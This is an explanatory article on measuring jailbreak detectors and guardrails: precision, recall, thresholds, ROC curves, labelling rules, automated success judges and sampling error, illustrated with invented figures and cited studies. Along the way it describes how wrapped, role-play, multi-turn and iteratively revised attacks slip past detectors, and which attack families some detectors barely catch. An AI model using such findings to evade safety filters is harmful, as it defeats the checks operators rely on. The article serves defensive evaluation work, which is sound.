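# Precision and recall in evaluating jailbreak detectors

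## What a jailbreak detector decides and how its errors are counted

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that examines a large language model's inputs and outputs and decides, for each item, whether someone is trying to make the model produce something it would otherwise refuse. Every attack the detector misses lowers its recall, and every harmless request it flags lowers its precision. Because neither measure reflects both kinds of error, judging the detector by only one of them can be badly misleading.

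The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's user, not someone who plants instructions in a document the model later reads. Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a detector is a second barrier, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "guardrail" for a component that returns either "allow" or "block"; on "block", the system sends the user a stock refusal instead of the model's response. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

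### Where a detector can sit

A detector placed before the model reads only the prompt. If it blocks the prompt, the model doesn't have to generate a response. Early detectors of this type measured little more than how statistically unusual the text was. Later ones analyze its meaning, and some use a language model to reason about the user's intent before giving a verdict. A detector placed after the model reads the response instead. It can check directly for harmful content, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it must wait for the model to write something.

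Some responses look harmless until one knows what the user asked, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's earlier separate prompt and response classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers paid to break the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older one and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which used about 50% more compute. The rate per query is roughly half, but the older system's rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so the comparison rests on very few events.

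Finally, a detector can look inside the model, at the long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, that a language model computes as it processes text. These may contain traces of a harmful request that the wording conceals. The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

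Detectors also differ in how much text they process at once: single words or word fragments, one whole prompt or response, or the conversation so far. This choice determines what one item is when errors are counted.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors do not produce a yes or a no. They produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a detector gives item x the score s(x; R), and the decision rule is:

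flag x if s(x; R) > τ

Here τ is the threshold and R is the reference data, the example prompts that the detector learned from or compares new prompts against. Changing R can change a prompt's score, and changing τ can change the decision even if the score stays the same. A detector that scores a response while the model is writing it applies its rule repeatedly, so one stray high value could flag a whole exchange. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's values over a sliding window during training.

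Each threshold produces one pair of error rates, called the detector's operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines the term this way, as the false-positive and true-positive rates of a fixed threshold. Some filters return only a verdict and no score, so they have a single operating point and their users cannot trade one error against the other.

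### The four outcomes

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts, and an evaluator runs one detector on it at a strict, a middle and a loose threshold. At each threshold, every item falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for the strict threshold.

| | Detector flags the item | Detector lets the item through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | True positive (TP): 600 | False negative (FN), or miss: 400 |
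| Harmless prompt | False positive (FP): 10 | True negative (TN): 9,990 |

Five measures follow from the four cells:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall, the share of attacks that get past it.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless prompts that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are attacks.
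- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Recall and miss rate divide by the number of attacks, and FPR divides by the number of harmless prompts, so each uses only one row of the table. Precision divides by the total of the "flags" column, which includes both attacks and harmless prompts, so it also depends on how common attacks are in the test set or the traffic. F1 is an average of precision and recall that sits closer to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall.

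At the three thresholds the invented detector does as follows.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 0.745 |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Loose | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 49.5% | 0.658 |

The two tighter settings are in a realistic range. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that works on a model's internal states and selects thresholds that keep the FPR on validation data below 0.1%. Tehabsim and colleagues treat an FPR of 1% as their stricter, deployment-oriented setting.

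Papers use different names for these quantities. Recall is also called the true-positive rate, the "detection rate" in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the "detection success rate" in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). Wang and colleagues call the miss rate the "pass guardrail rate", and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which compares guardrails for robots and similar systems, calls it the "bypass rate". Xin and colleagues also write FP for a harmful item that their filter lets through, which is usually called a false negative.

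When a system checks both the prompt and the response, an attack counts as detected if either check flags it. Xin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter against AutoDAN, a family of attacks, on the model Llama-2-7B. The filter flagged 38% of the attacks at the prompt and 11% at the response, and 57% passed both checks. Combined recall was therefore 43%. Adding the two detection rates gives 49% because it counts attacks flagged by both checks twice.

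Single summary figures, such as accuracy and F1, need even more care. Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is 96.3% at the strict threshold and 90.7% at the loose one, which catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks. A detector that never flags anything would score 90.9% on the same test set, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. The "weighted F1" in *GuardrailAgent* has a similar weakness because it averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts in proportion to their numbers. At the strict threshold, the invented detector would have a weighted F1 of 0.959, against 0.745 for attacks alone. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that recall, precision and F1 all change with the class that the evaluator designates as positive, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class that is. With harmless prompts as the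 positive class, the strict threshold would have a recall of 99.9%, even though the detector misses four attacks in ten.

### What happens when the threshold comes down

Lowering the threshold never removes a flag, because every item that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. It can add flags, so the number of true positives rises or stays the same. Recall does too, because the number of attacks in the test set is fixed. False positives and FPR also rise or stay the same, because the number of benign items is fixed.

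Precision behaves differently because both parts of its fraction grow. Suppose the lower threshold adds a batch of a attacks and b harmless prompts. The new precision is

(TP + a) / (TP + FP + a + b)

which always lies between the old precision and the precision of the new batch taken alone, a / (a + b). If attacks make up a smaller share of the batch than of the items already flagged, precision falls; if they make up a larger share, it rises. Between the strict and the middle threshold the invented detector picks up 300 more attacks and 90 more harmless prompts. That batch is 76.9% attacks, well under the 98.4% so far, and overall precision drops to 90%. The next batch, down to the loose threshold, holds 80 attacks and 900 harmless prompts. Only 8.2% of it is attacks, and precision collapses to 49.5%.

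Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, because a detector that works at all ranks most attacks near the top, and the share of attacks shrinks further down. But precision can also rise at some steps. Suppose the 50 items just below the strict threshold are all attacks. Lowering the threshold to include them would flag 650 attacks and still only 10 harmless prompts, raising precision from 98.4% to 98.5% and recall to 65%. If the highest-scoring item is harmless, precision starts at zero and rises at the first attack further down the list.

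### Curves over all thresholds

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) describe drawing it by sorting the test items by score, moving the cut-off through the list, and treating everything on the high side as flagged at each position. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. It never descends, because lowering the cut-off never removes a flag. The invented detector's curve passes through the points (0.1%, 60%), (1%, 90%) and (10%, 98%). An operator can also reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each item. For example, choosing between the strict and middle thresholds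 with equal probability gives an average recall of 75% at an average FPR of 0.55%.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC describes only the ranking and does not depend on where the threshold is set. Joining the three invented points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.983. Of this, 0.891 comes from FPRs above 10%, where few operators would want to run a detector, while FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. If recall at the strict threshold fell from 60% to 10% and the other two points did not change, AUROC would drop by only 0.0025. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore keep AUROC as a complementary measure of ranking and recommend recall at a stated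 low FPR as the main security figure.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. On a fixed test set, it represents the same tables of outcomes as the ROC curve, except where recall is zero. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's curve is nowhere below another's in one plot, it is nowhere below it in the other. The areas under the curves can still rank detectors differently. For a test set of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, they constructed one ranking with an AUROC of 0.813 and another with 0.875. The first had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.514 against 0.038, because it put more than half of the positives near the top. Drawing a straight line between two points on a precision-recall curve also gives the wrong precision. Halfway in recall between the middle and loose thresholds, the invented detector would flag 940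 attacks and about 550 harmless prompts, a precision of 63%, but a straight line would give almost 70%. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to show that the precision-recall curve, unlike the ROC curve, moves when the proportion of attacks changes.

### Why precision does not reveal misses

At the strict threshold, the invented detector raises 610 alarms, of which 600 are correct, and misses 400 attacks, 40% of the total. Someone who reviewed every alarm would find the ten false ones but none of the missed attacks, and might reasonably conclude that the detector rarely errs.

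Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so it does not depend on FN, the number of attacks the detector misses. With the same 600 true alarms and 10 false alarms, precision is 98.4% whether the detector misses 40, 400 or 4,000 attacks. Recall is 60% with 400 misses, but it would be 93.8% with 40 and 13% with 4,000.

A published result shows the same pattern, though less severely. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its detector, Arbiter, reached a recall of 96.15% and an F1 of 97.64% on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. If the F1 was calculated with attacks as the positive class, precision was about 99.2%. That means fewer than 1% of alarms were false, but the detector missed nearly 4% of attacks, a rate that can be worked out from recall but not from precision.

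Recall, by contrast, does not account for false positives. A detector that flagged all 11,000 items would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 9.1% and it would block every harmless prompt. F1 includes both errors but treats them as equally bad, and whether they are depends on what an attack could do and the harm a wrongful refusal does. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting recall and FPR at the same threshold, which requires a test set in which someone has already labelled all 1,000 attacks, including the 400 that the detector missed.

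## Defining an attack and a miss

At its middle threshold, the invented detector has a recall of 90% because evaluators decided that the test set holds 1,000 attacks and that 100 of them got through. They make such decisions before any detector runs, and different decisions can produce a different recall from the same flags.

### Form or intent

Many jailbreaks consist of a request and a wrapper, which is surrounding text meant to make the model comply, such as a role-play scenario. People also put harmless requests into wrappers, out of curiosity or to see whether the wrapper works, and an evaluator has to decide whether these prompts are attacks. NIST's definition doesn't answer this question, because a user can intend to get around restrictions while making a request that the restrictions don't cover.

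One option is to label prompts by their form. The documentation for Meta's small open detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is potentially harmful. An earlier version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, sorted text into benign, injection and jailbreak, and left developers to decide which categories counted as malicious. Two companies could therefore run the earlier model on the same prompts and report different recalls.

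The other option is to label by intent, meaning what the user is trying to obtain. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) treats harmfulness and adversarial form as separate axes, so it distinguishes a jailbreak technique applied to a harmless question from a harmful question asked directly. In its tests, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged no plainly worded harmful prompts in six of eleven harm categories and at most 20% in any category. Its recall is very low if every harmful request counts as an attack, but it was mostly right to let these prompts through if only attempts to override instructions count.

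Annotators who label by form can see the evidence in the text. Labelling by form also suits an operator who wants to find people preparing an attack, since someone who wraps a harmless question may be testing the wrapper before using it in a real attack. The argument for labelling by intent is that the harm comes from the request. A role-play prompt that asks for a bread recipe endangers nobody, and Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) count such prompts as harmless in *BELLS-O*. Attackers can also change the wording while keeping the goal, as Tehabsim and colleagues point out, so a definition tied to known forms may leave out new attacks.

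A prompt does not always reveal its writer's intent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 91% detection on prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench but only 24% on a private set with plausible professional contexts. In one private prompt, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks about access to a database. A real employee of the vendor could send the same words. Some of the 76% that went undetected may be failures of the detector, but others may be reasonable verdicts on text that does not reveal who wrote it.

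An evaluator can test whether a detector responds to the wrapper or to the request inside it by putting a harmful request and a harmless one into the same wrapper. A detector that flags both requests in most such pairs is reacting to the wrapper. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses pairs like these, matched for topic and position, to study how models recognise harm and refuse.

### Attempt or success

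A detector may let through an attack that the model then refuses. No harm follows, but the detector has still failed to recognise an attack. Waibl and colleagues would count this as a miss, because they think a detector should block anything that could be dangerous and should not have to tell which jailbreaks work. Meta likewise labels attacks regardless of their chance of success.

The main argument for counting failed attempts as attacks is that success depends on the model under attack. If only successes counted, an operator who replaced the model would have to relabel the test set, and the detector's recall could change even though the detector had not. Failed attempts can also be revised into successful ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections planted in web pages rather than jailbreaks, but the same problem arises. Against seven AI agents, the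 original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When a program revised each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Counting only successes would have removed at least 96% of the original injections from the attack set, including many that the program could make work.

An operator mostly wants to know how many harmful answers reach users. A detector that catches only attacks the model would have refused adds no protection, even if its recall on attempts is high. The model's refusals and the detector may also fail together, since a wrapper that disguises a request well enough to get past the model might get past the detector too. Recall on successful attacks would reveal this, provided the evaluator determines success with the detector switched off.

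An attack can also succeed only partially. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) distinguishes refusals, unrelated output and fragmentary or superficial information from detailed, actionable guidance. *DoubtProbe* (2026) labels a response harmful only if it materially assists the harmful request, so a high-level discussion of safety does not count. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete, clear and on-topic answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) counts responses that annotators labelled as partial successes as successes. A stricter definition leaves fewer attacks in the denominator of recall, and those that remain may be easier or harder to detect than those it excludes.

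### The same flags under three rules

Suppose the invented detector, still at its middle threshold, flags 67 prompts in a new batch of 100. The evaluator has also recorded how the model responds to each prompt without the detector.

| Prompts in the batch | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a wrapper, model answers | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful request in a wrapper, model refuses | 30 | 29 |
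| Harmless request in a wrapper | 20 | 19 |
| Plain harmful request, model refuses | 10 | 4 |
| Plain harmless request | 20 | 0 |

Labelling by form counts every wrapped prompt as an attack. Labelling by intent counts every harmful request, wrapped or not, and labelling by success counts only the harmful requests that the model answers.

| Rule | Attacks | Flagged | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
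| Form | 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% | 94.0% |
| Intent | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% | 71.6% |
| Success | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 22.4% |

The success rule gives the lowest recall even though it gives the fewest misses, because it removes 30 wrapped attacks, 29 of which the detector caught. Precision changes even more. Under the success rule, 33 flags on harmful requests that the model would have refused become false positives, which seems an unfair way to score the detector. The evaluator could instead leave failed attempts out of both classes. Recall would stay at 75%, while precision would rise to 15 out of 34, or 44.1%. Anyone comparing detectors needs to know which rule produced each figure.

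### Prompts, conversations and attackers

A single prompt may contain several items to count. Meta's detector reads at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer inputs into segments. If the detector flags only one segment of a five-segment attack, an evaluator who counts prompts records one catch, while an evaluator who counts segments and labels each one an attack records one catch and four misses.

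Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect by giving detectors the same web pages in three text formats. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a recall of 73.70% in its best single format and 87.68% when a flag in any format counted. Such a rule cannot lower recall, but it cannot lower FPR either, because each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless page.

Counting whole conversations makes sense when an attack develops over several turns, because each prompt may look harmless on its own. The detector must then take earlier turns into account. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), citing the survey by Wang and colleagues, notes that even guardrails that examine whole sessions remain substantially vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. A test set of single prompts, like the one Mariaccia and colleagues used, cannot measure this weakness. Conversation-level FPR is also higher than prompt-level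 FPR. If a detector has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless prompt, independently of the others, it will flag at least one prompt in about 18% of harmless 20-prompt conversations.

The attacker is the natural unit for an operator who suspends accounts. If someone sends k attack prompts and the detector flags each one independently with probability r, then

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

P(at least one miss) = 1 − r^k

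With r = 90% and k = 10, the detector is almost certain to flag this person at least once, but there is also a 65% chance that at least one attack gets through. If the first flag leads to a suspension, the first formula describes how often the operator identifies such an attacker. If a flag only blocks one prompt and the attacker can try again, the second formula is more relevant. In practice, prompts from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the detector's verdicts on them are not independent. In the extreme case where all ten prompts receive the same verdict, the chance of at least one flag is 90% and the chance that at least one attack gets through is 10%.

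### Late flags

When attacks are counted by conversation, the timing of a flag matters, because a detector may recognise an attack only after the model has given a harmful answer. For example, in 100 attack conversations where the model would eventually give a harmful answer, a detector might flag 70 before that answer, 15 after it and 15 never. Its recall is 70% if the purpose is to block harmful answers and 85% if the purpose is to find accounts for a human to review.

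Both figures are valid, but a test of blocking should not count a late flag as a catch. The same applies within a single response if the detector and the user both see the text as the model writes it, because a flag on the last sentence comes after the user has read the rest. An evaluator can report both figures if the test set records when harmful content first appears. Labels for the conversation as a whole may lack this information. Huang and colleagues, for example, follow the usual practice in studies of multi-turn attacks and grade only the model's final response. That grade shows whether the final response met the attacker's request, but not whether a flag two turns earlier would have come in time.

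### Refusals and missing verdicts

Sometimes a detector returns no usable verdict. It may time out or produce output that the software can't interpret, and a general-purpose language model used as a detector may refuse to process harmful text. The evaluator can count these cases as flags, count them as misses when the item is an attack, or leave them out.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25.12% and 30.11% of pages, depending on the format. For HTML pages, recall calculated from the reported accuracy, F1 and FPR is about 94% if refusals count as flags, 90% if the evaluator drops them and 52% if they count as misses. The model refused about 42% of the pages with an injection and 18% of the clean ones, so refusals were not random. Counting refusals as flags also raised FPR from 6.53% to 23.57%.

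The best rule for scoring a detector's refusals matches what the deployed system does with them. If the system blocks an item whenever the detector fails to answer, a refusal works as a flag and should count towards both FPR and recall. If the system lets the item through, a refusal on an attack is a miss. Dropping these items from the evaluation matches neither policy, although it can help show how well the detector performs when it answers.

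### Judges of jailbreak success

Labelling attacks by success requires reading the model's responses. Researchers often use an automated judge for this, a program that takes a harmful question and the model's response and classifies the jailbreak as successful or unsuccessful. Judges grade responses after an experiment and don't block anything, unlike deployed detectors. But they are classifiers too, and their errors end up in the labels. A judge's recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that it labels as successful.

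Huang and colleagues tested several judges on the same responses. They wrote 60 malicious questions, ten in each of six categories, applied 11 jailbreak methods to them and collected responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They removed responses with refusal phrases, which would have been easy to grade, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand, 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 on a random sample of 100 responses. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

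Two widely used judges erred in opposite directions. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how convincing and specific the response is, had a precision of 69.23% and a recall of 25.71%. JailbreakRadar had a recall of 98.63%, but it also judged most of the failed attacks successful. Of the 305 responses it labeled as successes, only 72 were successful, which matches the precision of 23.61% in the paper's results table. The paper's text gives the precision as 29.09%, which is the judge's accuracy. An evaluator relying on JailbreakRadar would have reported a success rate of 92% across the full set of responses, while the rate according to the human labels was 22%.

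StrongREJECT's results also probably exclude 16 responses for which the judge gave no verdict. The full set has 330 responses and 73 successes, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a test on 314 responses in which StrongREJECT detected 18 of 70 successes. Counting the three missing successes as misses would lower its recall from 25.7% to 24.7%.

Huang and colleagues propose JailMeter, a judge that extracts the relevant parts of a response before grading them. It reached a precision of 93.24% and a recall of 94.52%, though its developers chose the definition of success used in the test set. The judge used in an earlier attack paper, I-FSJ, detected none of the 73 successful attacks, yet its accuracy was 77.88%.

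The low recall of StrongREJECT depends on the model that applies its rubric. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and when they switched to the more capable GPT-5.1, precision and recall fell to zero. Mu later tested the rubric on the same 330 responses with a version of the open model Qwen modified to refuse less. Accuracy was 93.0% and F1 was 85.0%, which implies a recall of about 89%. A paper that names the rubric but not the model therefore leaves out much of what determines its labels.

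### How wrong labels change recall

Suppose a share ε of the items in the attack set are not really attacks. The detector flags a share r of the real attacks and a share f of the mislabelled items. The recall that the evaluator measures is then

measured recall = (1 − ε) × r + ε × f

and the error is −ε × (r − f). If the detector flags mislabelled items less often than real attacks, measured recall is too low; if it flags them more often, measured recall is too high.

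If 50 of the 1,000 supposed attacks are ordinary harmless prompts, and the invented detector at its middle threshold (r = 90%) flags 1% of them, its measured recall falls to about 85.6%. With 100 such prompts, it falls to 81.1%. Even a detector that caught every real attack and never flagged a harmless prompt would score only 95% with 50 bad labels, so a small difference between two very good detectors may be due more to the mislabeled prompts than to the detectors' ability to catch attacks.

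If the 50 items are harmless requests in wrappers and the evaluator meant to label by intent, the error raises measured recall instead. The detector flagged 95% of such requests in the batch of 100 prompts. At that rate, measured recall would be 90.25%, slightly above the true figure. A judge with low precision can cause a much larger error. If its precision matches JailbreakRadar's on the 330 responses, about 76% of the attacks it labels successful will be failures. A detector that flags 75% of real successes and 97% of failures would then have a measured recall of about 92% on successful attacks.

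Real attacks can also end up in the harmless set. If this happens at random, expected recall does not change, but every flag on such an attack counts as a false positive and lowers measured precision. If annotators overlook the same attacks as the detector, measured recall rises. Moving 50 of the invented detector's 100 misses to the harmless set would raise its recall from 90% to 94.7%, even though it still catches the same 900 attacks.

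This is a particular risk when models help to build the test set. To select injections from real web traffic, Chen and colleagues asked three language models to examine each page twice and kept the page if at least four of the six votes indicated an injection. This rule excludes many doubtful cases, but it is also likely to exclude injections that most models fail to recognise. One of the three models, GPT-5.5, was later tested as a detector. Human review does not remove every error either. In the paired prompts of *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, one supposedly harmless counterpart still contained a harmful request and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed no measured effect by more than 0.81 percentage points, but this check could not show whether the remaining counterparts were sound.

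If the mislabelled items are mostly ordinary harmless prompts, the misses are the best place to look for them. With 50 such items among 1,000 supposed attacks, the invented detector would appear to miss about 145, and about a third of these would be labelling errors. If the mislabelled items are instead harmless requests in wrappers, the detector will flag nearly all of them, and an evaluator who checks only the misses will find two or three of the 50.

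## Collecting attack samples and measuring recall

Even if every label is correct, a recall figure describes only the attacks that the evaluator collected. At its middle threshold, the invented detector flags 900 of 1,000 attack samples, but it could reach almost the same total with very uneven performance across attack families. Suppose 900 of the samples belong to families that the detector handles well, and it flags 891 of them (99%). The other 100 belong to a single family, and it flags only 10 of those. Its pooled recall would be 90.1% (901 of 1,000), and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that the detector misses 90% of the samples from one family.

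### Pooled and per-family recall

Pooled recall is a weighted average. If family k makes up a share w_k of the attack set and the detector flags a share r_k of that family, then

pooled recall = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + … + w_K × r_K

Each family's weight in pooled recall depends on how many samples of it the evaluator collects, which may mostly reflect which prompts were easy to find. If the weak family made up half of the attack set instead of a tenth, the same detector would have a pooled recall of 54.5%. The mix of attacks in real use is different again. Once word spreads that the weak family works, it may account for most of the attacks an operator receives, and recall would then approach 10%.

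Giving every attack family equal weight removes the effect of sample counts on mean recall, but the mean can still hide low recall on one family. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had a mean recall of 74.2% over twelve families but caught only 0.2% of the samples in one of them. Readers therefore need the recall for each family and the number of samples used to measure it.

The mix of attacks can even determine which of two detectors looks better. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran two of Meta's detectors on the same prompts. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful content, flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7% of the plain requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks. In a test set of these two categories, Llama Guard has the higher pooled recall if plain requests make up more than about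 24% of the set. Below that share, Prompt Guard 2 does. Llama Guard also had an FPR of 3.0%, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2, so even the per-category figures are not a fair comparison.

Recall can vary as much with the subject of a request as with the attack technique. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 detectors on content from eight domains. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the violations in cybersecurity but 3.4% of those based on the EU's data protection law. An evaluator who tests every attack family only with requests about hacking would learn little about how the detector handles the same families on other subjects.

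### Assembling the set

One way to build an attack set is to gather prompts that people have written, but this takes a lot of sorting. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) started with 3,219 prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites that an earlier project had labelled as jailbreaks. Removing duplicates left 2,674, and they kept about 900 of these. Some of the rest were harmful requests with no wrapper, borderline or harmless prompts, or instructions for using a prompt. Many others were role-play stories written for one purpose, which they excluded because they wanted only wrappers that work with many requests. Another evaluator might reasonably have kept those stories.

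Most of the wrappers came without a harmful request. The researchers gave each of these a different request from a pool of more than 3,900, so that a detector could not do well by memorising a few common ones. They took the harmless half of the test set from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Among 1,200 WildChat prompts that had led a model to produce toxic text, they found 54 jailbreaks. They didn't search the remaining prompts by hand, so some failed jailbreaks may still be labelled harmless.

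Kang and colleagues instead started from written rules. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents and had language models write content that broke each rule, along with harmless content on the same topic. This makes gaps in coverage easy to see, because every rule needs its own examples. However, much of the test set came from one generation process, and its phrasing may differ from that of real attackers. Combining collected and generated samples can offset some of these weaknesses, provided the evaluator reports results for the two sources separately.

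### Confidence intervals for miss rates

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 attack samples. Its measured miss rate is 10%, but another 100 samples from the same source would probably give a different count. An exact binomial 95% interval expresses this uncertainty, and here it runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true miss rate were at the lower end, 10 or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

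For the invented detector, which misses 100 of 1,000 attacks at its middle threshold, the interval is 8.2% to 12.0%. Ten times as many samples make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

The detector flagged 10 of 100 samples from the weak family in the opening example, so its recall on that family lies between 4.9% and 17.6%. This range is imprecise, but it is more than enough to show that the detector barely covers the family. Small samples can reveal a large gap in coverage much more easily than they can confirm high recall. The smallest family in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues had 19 samples, and the detector mentioned above caught 13 of them (68.4%). The exact interval for that recall is 43% to 87%.

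A detector that catches every attack in a test may still miss others. If the true miss rate is m and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n samples is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n. With 300 samples the limit is 0.99%, or 1.22% if the evaluator uses the stricter 2.5% cut-off of a two-sided interval. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% on this basis requires about 3,000 independent samples with no misses.

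If an evaluator calculates separate 95% intervals for the recall of twelve attack families, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 46%. The family with the lowest measured recall may therefore rank last partly by chance, so it makes sense to collect more samples of it before drawing conclusions.

When two detectors run on the same attacks, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by looking only at the samples on which they disagree. Suppose one misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the other misses 80, giving recalls of 90% and 92%. If the second catches everything the first does plus 20 more, it is right in all 20 disagreements, which would almost never happen by chance if the detectors were equally good. If they miss entirely different attacks, they disagree on 180, split 100 to 80, and equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about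 16% of the time.

### Many samples from few templates

These calculations assume that each sample is a separate test of the detector. Attack sets often violate this assumption, because one wrapper combined with 50 different requests yields 50 samples that a detector is likely to treat alike. A standard approximation for the effective number of samples is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of samples, m is the number made from each template, and ρ measures how strongly the verdicts on samples from the same template agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Suppose the invented detector's 1,000 attacks came from 20 templates with 50 samples each. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 39 independent samples, and the margin of error around the 10% miss rate would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 9.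 If ρ were 1, they would carry as much information as 20 independent samples.

About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts in Piet and colleagues' attack set come from 76 templates, and the popular templates appear more often than the rest. If a detector missed none of 3,000 independent prompts, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.1%. If it gave the same verdict on every prompt from a template, the same score would amount to no misses in 76 tests, and the limit would be about 3.9%. The true limit is probably between the two.

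Samples can also share a request instead of a wrapper. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the detector caught almost none of the 500 samples in the SAA family, but those samples all make essentially the same request, so the failure might have been specific to it. The researchers then assembled 850 SAA samples with 850 distinct requests. The detector caught 0.7% of them, so the weakness extended to other requests. Adding more samples with the original request could not have shown this.

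Evaluators often calculate confidence intervals for recall with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing samples and records how much recall varies between them. When many prompts share a template, drawing prompts individually makes the interval too narrow. Drawing whole templates, with all their prompts, corrects this. Neither method accounts for attack strategies missing from the set, a limitation that Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge for their own bootstrap intervals.

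### Overlap with training data

A detector may also score well because its developers trained it on samples much like those in the test. Setting aside a random portion of a dataset for testing does little to prevent this, because those samples have the same origin and format as the training samples.

Fomin measured the effect by training linear probes on 18 datasets (17 after merging two closely related ones). Under the usual procedure of training on four fifths of the samples and testing on the rest, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time from training and tested the probe on it, AUROC fell to 0.912. Six datasets contained only attacks, and recall on them ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. The highest recall was on InjecAgent, where a probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, detected none of the attacks.

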